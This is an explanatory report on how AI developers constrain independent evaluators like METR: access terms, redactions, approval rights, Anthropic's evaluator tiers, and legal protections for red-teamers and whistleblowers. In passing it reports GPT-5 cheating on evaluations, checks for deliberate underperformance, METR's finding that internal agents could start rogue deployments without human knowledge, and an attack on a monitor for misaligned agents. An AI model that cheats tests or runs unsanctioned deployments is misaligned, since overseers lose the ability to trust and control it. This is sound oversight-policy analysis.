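METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 on more restrictive terms. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

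OpenAI reviewed the report before METR published it, and METR disclosed this in a note on independence. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. They covered details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also considered such a review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

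He may well be right about the conclusions, but the deletions from the checklist are awkward because METR trusted its own results partly on the basis of OpenAI's answers. Without the specific wording, readers can't tell how firm the assurances were. The list appeared in a forum comment, so many readers of the report will never have seen it.

METR described OpenAI's control over publication explicitly in later evaluations. In its note on the November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the post. The same words appear in its June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol. For that evaluation, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a version it calls "railfree", the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model as a coding agent, and OpenAI's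 updated answers to a questionnaire.

Lawyers can plausibly say that they are checking for trade secrets, but confidentiality doesn't explain why the communications team, which looks after the company's image, should also have to approve. Readers at least learn from the notes that METR needed permission, but that alone doesn't show what METR changed or left out to get it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

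Between the two later OpenAI evaluations, METR tried a different process with four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

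None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In its main finding, which was somewhat unflattering, METR judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make them highly robust against countermeasures.

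The companies could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and they could leave silently at any point before approving its disclosure. Since the private reports came first, a company could have read what METR thought of it and then left. A fifth company could in principle have taken part and withdrawn without readers knowing. The option to leave also gave each company leverage in disputes over redactions, because METR knew that pushing too hard might lead the company to withdraw entirely.

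In an unusually frank footnote, METR explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

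A careful evaluator would often leave out a claim it couldn't defend, even if it had no relationships to protect. Avoiding comparisons probably hurt readers more, because a regulator or customer would very much like to know which of four companies monitors its agents worst, and METR was one of the few organizations that could have given an informed answer. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But METR held back even though the developers had no approval right, so taking that right away doesn't by itself make an evaluator write as if it had no relationships to protect.

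The report's statement on redactions also depended on METR's judgment. METR told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It admitted that they had removed some interesting supporting details that it did not specifically flag, because it did not consider them important enough.

OpenAI took part in this pilot without an approval right, but METR's improved terms did not carry over to its next OpenAI evaluation. A few months later, OpenAI had the right to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because the post concerned a single new product, while the pilot report spread its criticism over four companies.

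### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Meanwhile, METR and Anthropic had developed another way to deal with secret evidence. Anthropic writes a risk report and gives METR a fuller version than the public gets, and METR publishes a review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and other materials. The review summarizes Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version. In a later review, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

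This process also has to allow for a company changing its report after the evaluator has criticized it. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It promised another update if the final public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Without the original review, readers of the corrected report might never learn what METR had objected to.

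### The October 2026 arrangement between Anthropic and METR

After hard negotiations, Anthropic announced an arrangement on October 15, 2026, that combines the deepest access so far with more freedom to publish. Clubic reports that Anthropic gives the six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

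Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. According to NDTV, METR said its report would openly describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations. A day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers in general should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

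How much power Anthropic keeps depends on what the narrow categories are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists customer data, information under attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. But NDTV lists the same three as things METR isn't allowed to see. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's power to delete would be very modest, because METR would mostly not have this material, apart from architecture details that Anthropic chooses to share. However, Anthropic also names computing and training information as commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. If the categories also cover this information, Anthropic could make many of the deletions it made in the study of research acceleration.

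METR's right to dispute redactions gives Anthropic a reason not to overuse them, since a public complaint from an evaluator it chose would be embarrassing. But if METR said that a deletion hid something important and Anthropic said that it protected a secret, nobody would settle the dispute, and readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the passage. METR's high bar for objecting in the pilot also suggests that it will rarely dispute redactions.

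The arrangement had apparently not produced a public report by late November. METR's *Updates* page listed reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on October 20 and the other on November 5, but attributed neither to the embedded team. McCandlish said that the work on research acceleration had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The broad redactions in that assessment are therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke its October promise, but they do show how much the company was willing to delete, three weeks after making it, when its agreement allowed deletions.

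### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers, and other evaluators get less. NDTV describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions.
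- The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review.

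Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with the company. This has some justification, because a newcomer can misread a test result, and a careless report on biological weapons could help somebody build one. But Anthropic could correct misreadings with a right to comment and delete dangerous details with a right to redact, so neither concern requires the power to stop the whole report.

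Secrecy doesn't explain the approval right very well either, because evaluators in the first tier see the fewest secrets. The tiers seem to reflect how much Anthropic trusts each evaluator. This gives SecureBio an incentive to avoid a harsh review, because Anthropic will read the review before deciding whether to promote SecureBio. SecureBio may well write a harsh review anyway, but readers would have more reason to trust its conclusions if Anthropic based promotions on criteria it had published beforehand.

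### OpenAI's stated terms

OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This is a real concession compared with the approval it required in June. As stated, though, it is less than METR got from Anthropic, which let METR say if it thought a redaction was unjustified.

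OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own when Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI signed its agreements with embedded evaluators in November. In the meantime, some criticism from inside the company reached the public. On October 22, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

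### Whether deeper access came with more control

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's power over publication | What readers were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | The model's reasoning; answers to a checklist | Review before publication, with redactions | That OpenAI had reviewed the report; a list of redactions in a later forum comment |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model; raw chain of thought; answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the whole post | That a non-disclosure agreement applied and OpenAI's approval was necessary |
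| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Most capable internal models; non-public information on their use and monitoring | Redaction of any non-public information; silent exit; a week's notice | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions; METR's account of its own restraint |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 11 weeks of internal data; staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Main conclusions; that most of the best evidence was missing; descriptions of important redactions |
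| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | Narrow investigations | Approval | That evaluators need approval |
| Anthropic's second tier, October 2026 | More information than the first tier | Redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | That evaluators can publish without approval |
| METR in Anthropic's third tier, October 2026 | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute; no veto | The general terms; no report from the embedded team by late November |

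In these arrangements, developers mostly had less power to stop a report when they gave the evaluator deeper access. Anthropic designed its tiers that way, and OpenAI had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR saw more of the company's internal practices than it did when testing GPT-5.6 Sol. But deeper access also means the evaluator sees more confidential information that the developer can remove from a report. For the acceleration study, Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data" and then removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

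Developers may be giving both deeper access and freedom to publish to the evaluator they trust most, so the table doesn't show that an evaluator can win that freedom simply by asking for deeper access. METR appears in almost every row, and it spent years building relationships with these companies before it got its best terms. It has also said that it holds back to keep those relationships strong. A more combative evaluator might get neither the access nor the freedom to publish.

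## Protection from lawsuits and account bans

METR negotiated its terms with developers that already knew it, but most people who want to test a model don't negotiate anything. A graduate student who wants to test whether a chatbot would write malware, for example, opens an ordinary account and accepts terms of service that may well forbid the test. She could then be sued for breach of contract, under the main American anti-hacking law, or under copyright law, but the company is far more likely to close her account.

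### Breach of contract and loss of the account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven AI companies and describes what happened to researchers who tested their models. Usage policies generally ban requests for a range of harmful outputs, including some that are legal to produce. Because the terms of service incorporate the usage policy, anyone who violates the policy also breaches the contract, even a researcher with good motives.

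A lawsuit over such a breach seems unlikely. The company would have trouble showing that a few hundred prompts cost it much money, and suing a student would hurt its reputation. None of the legal disputes that Longpre and colleagues cite involves an AI developer suing a safety researcher.

A company can close an evaluator's account much more easily than it can sue, since it needs no court and often gives no reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and Midjourney suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or how good the research was.

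The paper describes one case openly. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator has what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. He lost his subscription fees, and opening new accounts was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But many researchers use the same account for all their work, so a ban can end projects unrelated to the offending test. In informal discussions, researchers told the team that they sometimes picked milder attacks for this reason, waited for others to go first, or shared findings only with close contacts. These discussions left out people who had been too worried to start such research, so they may understate the problem.

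### The anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. Breaking into a developer's servers or using a stolen password clearly falls under the act. It's much less clear whether using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) does, because the evaluator has permission to use the chatbot, just not in this way.

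In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the act narrowly. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not merely by misusing information she is allowed to obtain. That helps the student, whose prompts go through the same channel as everyone else's. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether this takes a technical barrier. Her position gets worse if she opens a second account after a ban, because the company has by then told her to stay away.

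Longpre and colleagues cite one case in which an AI developer alleged that research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this allegation against the New York Times when it tried to get the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed. Other developers could make the same argument, although a defendant in a major copyright case has far more reason to do so than a developer who objects to a student's research.

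The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in 2022 by announcing that it would no longer seek CFAA charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety.

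The policy binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue. It also concerns security flaws, and a prosecutor might not consider a chatbot's racist answers a security flaw. Because the policy is not a statute, a later administration could withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues note that only legislation could guarantee protection from criminal charges.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A classic example is the encryption on a DVD, but software can be copyrighted too, so researchers worried that the section might cover AI safeguards. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and one already protects good-faith security research.

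In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Supporters broadened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which also covers other harmful outputs. NTIA, the federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult on exemptions, supported enabling this research. The Office denied the petition in October 2024, but its reasoning was more favorable to researchers than the denial suggests.

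The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examines the barriers that researchers said they had to get around. A login is clearly an access control, so hacking past one could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described using valid logins in ways that broke the terms of service, and most district courts that have considered this don't treat it as circumvention. The Office likewise didn't consider it circumvention to open a new account after a ban, though it said it did not approve of doing so.

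Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Section 1201 protects measures that require people to supply something, such as a password, to get access, which rate limits don't do. A researcher who waits longer between requests is complying with the limit anyway. The Copyright Office also doubted that switching internet addresses counts as circumvention, but it had little evidence on this.

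The Office then concluded that guardrails (such as filters on prompts and outputs, hidden instructions to the model, and training that teaches the model to refuse) do not control access to a work, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other. The Office doubted that fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing would violate section 1201 either, partly because people can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

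The Copyright Office decided that the companies' control of their own platforms was obstructing the research. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing accounts. In support, the Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions". IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a senior official at the Office, as saying that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

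The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence of fear. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a coalition of security companies and academics, pointed to an open letter signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, and argued that the Office had never before required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof for related exemptions. The Office looked for research that section 1201 in particular had prevented and found none.

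The Office did find signs that account bans hinder research. In one study of jailbreaks, researchers had to limit their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to suspension. They tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. The Office also noted that Southen had finished his project by opening more accounts, and that nobody had shown that Midjourney threatened him under section 1201.

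This standard is hard to meet because abandoned research rarely leaves a record. But the Office was right about causation, since a researcher who fears losing her account would still fear it even with an exemption.

The Hacking Policy Council, part of the coalition, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that its members' techniques don't violate section 1201. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that the council was pleased with the answer. The win is partial because the Office relied on a limited record and considered only AI that companies run as an online service, and because a court could disagree.

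The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions to section 1201. In October 2026 it sorted the proposals into ten classes and gave supporters until December 7 to submit evidence, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research should last until October 2030. In 2024 the Office invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. Even with an exemption, they would still be subject to the terms of service.

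### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues wanted the companies to voluntarily offer both a legal and a technical safe harbor. To qualify, researchers would have to follow a vulnerability disclosure policy, a set of rules on how to test and when to reveal a flaw. Both safe harbors would cover any flaw in the system, including every kind of output that the usage policy forbids.

A particularly important condition of the legal safe harbor is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had promised not to pursue certain security researchers, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company, because the company can decide that she acted in bad faith. Under the proposal, she could defend her conduct in court.

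The technical safe harbor is harder to design because the company has to tell researchers and criminals apart while they are using the model. One of the two solutions Longpre and colleagues suggest is to have universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. The University of Michigan had already played this role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could undermine this approach by accepting only a few partners or leaving out its critics.

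Under the other approach, researchers register their plans in advance and can appeal a suspension. They state their affiliation, research goals, timeline and the forbidden topics they intend to test. If a filter flags the account, the company checks what the researcher did against the plan. Ideally, an independent reviewer then decides any appeal by a fixed deadline. The suggested limit is 30 days.

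The paper's comparison shows how far companies were from this in early 2024:

| Company | Safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave users reasons | Offered appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
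| Midjourney | None | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

The policies labeled "partial" differed considerably. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere had no formal safe harbor but allowed stress tests if testers reported any harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the results responsibly. OpenAI came closest to the proposal. After reading a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the limits of this protection remained unclear.

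### Policies and templates since 2024

That comparison is too old to show what an evaluator risks today. The models have changed, and OpenAI's quick revision shows how easily a company can rewrite its policy. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) took the issue to policymakers, arguing that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

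*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections. It noted that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. But the brief drew on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence of what had changed over the intervening year.

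In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment for companies to adopt. HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other companies, so it benefits if more of them invite outside testing. It already offered a similar statement for security research, and the new one covers tests of AI systems. A company that adopts it declares good-faith AI research to be authorized and promises not to take legal action over it. Because a CFAA claim depends on a lack of authorization, a company that has publicly authorized a test will struggle to argue that the test was hacking.

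A template protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, so in 2026 an uninvited tester still has to read the policy of each company whose model she wants to test. She should check whether the policy covers harmful outputs as well as security flaws, who decides whether she acted in good faith, and whether it protects her from an account ban. A bug bounty is no substitute for such a policy, because it may cover only the flaws that the company has chosen to pay for. OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents, for instance, does not by itself permit a study of how its chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers.

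### Three cases

Suppose the student writes 500 jailbreak prompts to measure how often a chatbot's safeguards against malware fail. She uses her own account, never runs the malware, and shortens the dangerous answers in her paper. She has probably broken the terms of service. The Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that she hasn't violated section 1201, and a CFAA claim against her looks weak. A full legal safe harbor would remove most of the remaining risk of a lawsuit. A safe harbor that covers only security research might not, because the company could argue that a chatbot that writes malware has a safety flaw rather than a security flaw.

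An evaluator who tests an image generator by asking for sexual images of children could be prosecuted even if the company allowed the test. Generating some kinds of content is a crime in certain places, including for research, and a company can't waive criminal law.

A second researcher finds a jailbreak that works nearly every time and publishes it before the company has fixed it. Under the proposal, his protection depends on the disclosure policy. If the policy gives the company 90 days and he publishes on day 10 without having reported the flaw, he loses his safe harbor. This seems fair, since he has given a working attack to anyone who wants it. If he reports the flaw and publishes on day 91, he should keep his protection even if the company has done nothing.

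The disclosure policy needs a fixed deadline after which the evaluator may publish. If he had to wait until the company declared the flaw fixed, the company could delay publication forever, as if it had a right of approval. Waiting for a fix is a particular problem in AI because a developer may be able to block one jailbreak prompt without removing the underlying weakness. The policy could let the evaluator publish the failure rate early and withhold the exact prompts for longer.

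A third researcher loses her account because an automated filter has flagged her prompts. A legal safe harbor wouldn't help her, because nobody has threatened to sue her. A technical safe harbor would help if she had registered her plan, because the company could see that the flagged prompts matched it. Under the scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketch, the company could suspend her if she hadn't registered.

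Even a successful appeal could come too late. Developers withdraw or change models, sometimes without announcing it, so after 30 days she may be unable to finish the experiment on the model she started with. A better rule would keep a registered account open during the appeal unless the company had specific evidence of danger. Companies would probably resist this, with some justification, for the riskiest subjects, such as biological weapons.

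### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection depends on a person's conduct, so criminals couldn't get it just by calling themselves researchers. A fraudster caught generating phishing emails could claim that he was measuring the safeguards, but he would have to show that he had followed the rules on testing, privacy and disclosure. He couldn't show this if he had sent the emails to real people and never reported a flaw. His conduct would still be illegal, and the company could sue him.

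This answer works well for the legal safe harbor, because a court looks at the evidence afterward, when it is usually clear whether someone reported a flaw or exploited it. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim also rarely deters criminals, so a company gives up little by promising not to sue people who follow its rules.

The answer is weaker for the technical safe harbor. If a company leaves an account open and the account holder turns out to be a terrorist, the company can't take back the instructions the model gave him. It has to judge him before or during the test, when it knows much less than a court would know later. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) similarly notes that a model's owner may want assurance during the test that evaluators are staying within the safe harbor, which may require letting the owner see what they do. Like the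 logs kept on invited evaluators, this could reveal what weakness a researcher suspects, and the owner could fix it before she had measured it.

Registration reduces the danger but shuts out some honest testers. Under the paper's scheme, the company would consider whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution. Southen, the artist whose bans the paper cites, might well have failed that check. Companies could check affiliations only for the most dangerous subjects. Someone who tests whether an image generator copies film stills poses little risk to the public, even without a university affiliation.

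Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the tradeoff between wider participation and misuse needs more empirical study. A company could provide some evidence by running a technical safe harbor for a year and publishing how many registered accounts it suspended, how many appeals succeeded, and how many registered users turned out to be malicious.

### Why a safe harbor adds no access

A safe harbor removes the penalties for testing systems that researchers can already access, but it doesn't require developers to give them more access. Longpre and colleagues designed theirs for released models and did not cover testing before release. They say that if companies choose to offer earlier or deeper access, a technical safe harbor is a precondition for wider participation.

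With both safe harbors in place, a researcher could try a thousand jailbreaks on a chatbot that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, without fearing a lawsuit or a ban. If they all failed, she would still need the helpful-only version to interpret the result, and neither safe harbor entitles her to it.

A developer can also reduce researchers' ordinary access without breaking a promise not to sue them or ban their accounts. The academics who supported the exemption complained to the Copyright Office that companies had limited how much additional use researchers could buy, withdrawn models during a study, and stopped providing log-probabilities. Partly because of such restrictions, researchers have done much of their work on models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own computers without an account. But they learn little from this work about the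 safeguards of a model that only its developer can run.

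## Protection for reporting concerns

A safe harbor protects an evaluator for testing a model, but not for warning somebody that the developer is ignoring a serious danger. Whether the law protects her warning depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells, and what the company then does to her, and her report has to qualify on all four. For example, an engineer who tells a regulator about a fraud may be safe from dismissal, while a colleague who tells a journalist about the same fraud may have no protection.

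Legislators wrote most whistleblower law for employees. The obvious way to punish an employee is to fire her, and a court can undo much of that harm by ordering the company to rehire her and pay her lost wages. This model fits outsiders poorly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists both whistleblower protections and safe harbors for outside evaluators as ways to make the industry more transparent. The first suits an engineer who reports a concern, and the second suits an academic who tests a model. An embedded evaluator fits neither category neatly, because she sees roughly what an employee sees but someone else pays her salary.

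### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains whistleblower rules specifically for developers of the most advanced models. The rules protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A safety researcher or security engineer therefore qualifies, but an accountant who sees an alarming email probably doesn't.

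The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

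*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the catastrophic threshold as too high. The criticism has merit, since an engineer who sees a monitoring failure can rarely estimate how many people it might kill. But the paper leaves out the second ground. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a breach of the framework without making that estimate. This helps less if the framework is vague.

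If the company punishes an employee who reported a concern and she sues, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps an employee who can't see the company's internal emails.

Contractors don't get these protections. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. SB 53 doesn't explicitly say that a protected employee must work for the developer, so a METR employee whose job is to assess these risks could argue that she is covered. A court would probably disagree, because the rules are part of the Labor Code and are mostly written as if the developer employs the person who reports.

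### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, has a lower threshold. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the danger involves no violation of law. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and individual contractors who work for the business and have no employees. The law could therefore protect a freelancer whom a developer hires directly to attack its chatbot. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

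Section 740 is much less useful to employees of evaluation organizations, because it concerns the practices of the reporter's own employer. A METR employee who reports a dangerous practice at OpenAI, for example, is reporting on a company that doesn't employ her.

Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is another. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered employees who believe in good faith that a practice of their employer poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Like New York's law, the Act concerns the employer's own practices, so it has the same limitation for evaluators.

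### Lawson v. FMR

American law has already extended one employee protection to people who work for contractors. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids retaliation against employees who report shareholder fraud. The act applies to public companies and their contractors, but it was unclear whether it protected the contractors' own employees.

The Supreme Court answered this question in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies that managed and advised the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds had public shareholders but, like most mutual funds, no employees. Both alleged that their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about possible fraud. The Court held, six to three, that the act protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. It reasoned in part that Congress had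 wanted to encourage outside accountants and lawyers to speak up, because Enron's had been in a position to see the fraud. The dissenters warned that the ruling could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

*Lawson* helps an evaluator's employee in a narrow set of cases. Suppose a consulting firm tests a publicly traded developer's safeguards, and one of the firm's employees finds that the developer has lied to investors about how well the safeguards work. If the firm fires her to please the developer, she can sue the firm. But if the developer cancels the firm's contract, the ruling gives the firm no claim, because the act protects employees' jobs and not contractors' business. The act also doesn't cover a danger that the developer has described honestly to its shareholders.

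### The federal bill

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect reports of security lapses that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI. It would also protect reports of an "AI violation", which includes breaches of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

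The second half of that definition is the bill's main advantage. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because the danger wasn't obviously illegal. The bill would protect an employee who reasonably believed the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

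An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The bill explicitly covers current and former independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors, but the 2025 text already included them. The bill defines an employer as whoever pays a person for work, which matters more to evaluators. A freelancer paid by OpenAI could invoke the bill against OpenAI, but a METR employee's employer is METR, which gets no money from developers. A lawyer might ask whether the free tokens METR receives count as "any compensation", but a court would have to read the definition very broadly to make OpenAI the employer of METR's staff.

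Another problem is that the bill limits who may receive a report. Its list includes regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people with the relevant authority at the reporter's own employer. If a METR employee warns OpenAI's head of safety about a danger, the bill doesn't clearly protect her, because OpenAI isn't her employer. Nor does the list include METR, so an OpenAI employee who takes a concern there has told somebody outside it. Embedded evaluation depends on both conversations. Even the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that probably understands such a warning best, may not be on the list, because it is not a regulator.

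Grassley tried to speed up the bill in late September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defense bill was also unfinished, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending.

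### The EU directive

European law comes closest to protecting evaluators. Since August 2026, Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower directive, has covered reports of infringements of the AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor or supplier. A METR employee stationed at a developer would probably qualify.

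The directive also protects legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. If a METR employee makes a protected report, METR may therefore have a claim. The directive forbids retaliation including early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services, blacklisting and loss of business. No American law discussed here offers comparable protection.

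The person must be reporting a breach of law, a requirement that may be no narrower in practice than the American standard of a substantial and specific danger. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that refuses to fix a serious danger may well be violating that duty, and the person who reports it needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it is.

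However, the directive defines a reporting person as a human being. If METR as an organization sends a warning to the European Commission and no individual makes a report, METR may have no basis for claiming protection. It would be safer for a named employee to report through the proper channel. Protection also comes through member states' national laws, so an evaluator in California working at a developer there would probably struggle to use it, even if the model is sold in Europe.

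### When the law overrides a non-disclosure agreement

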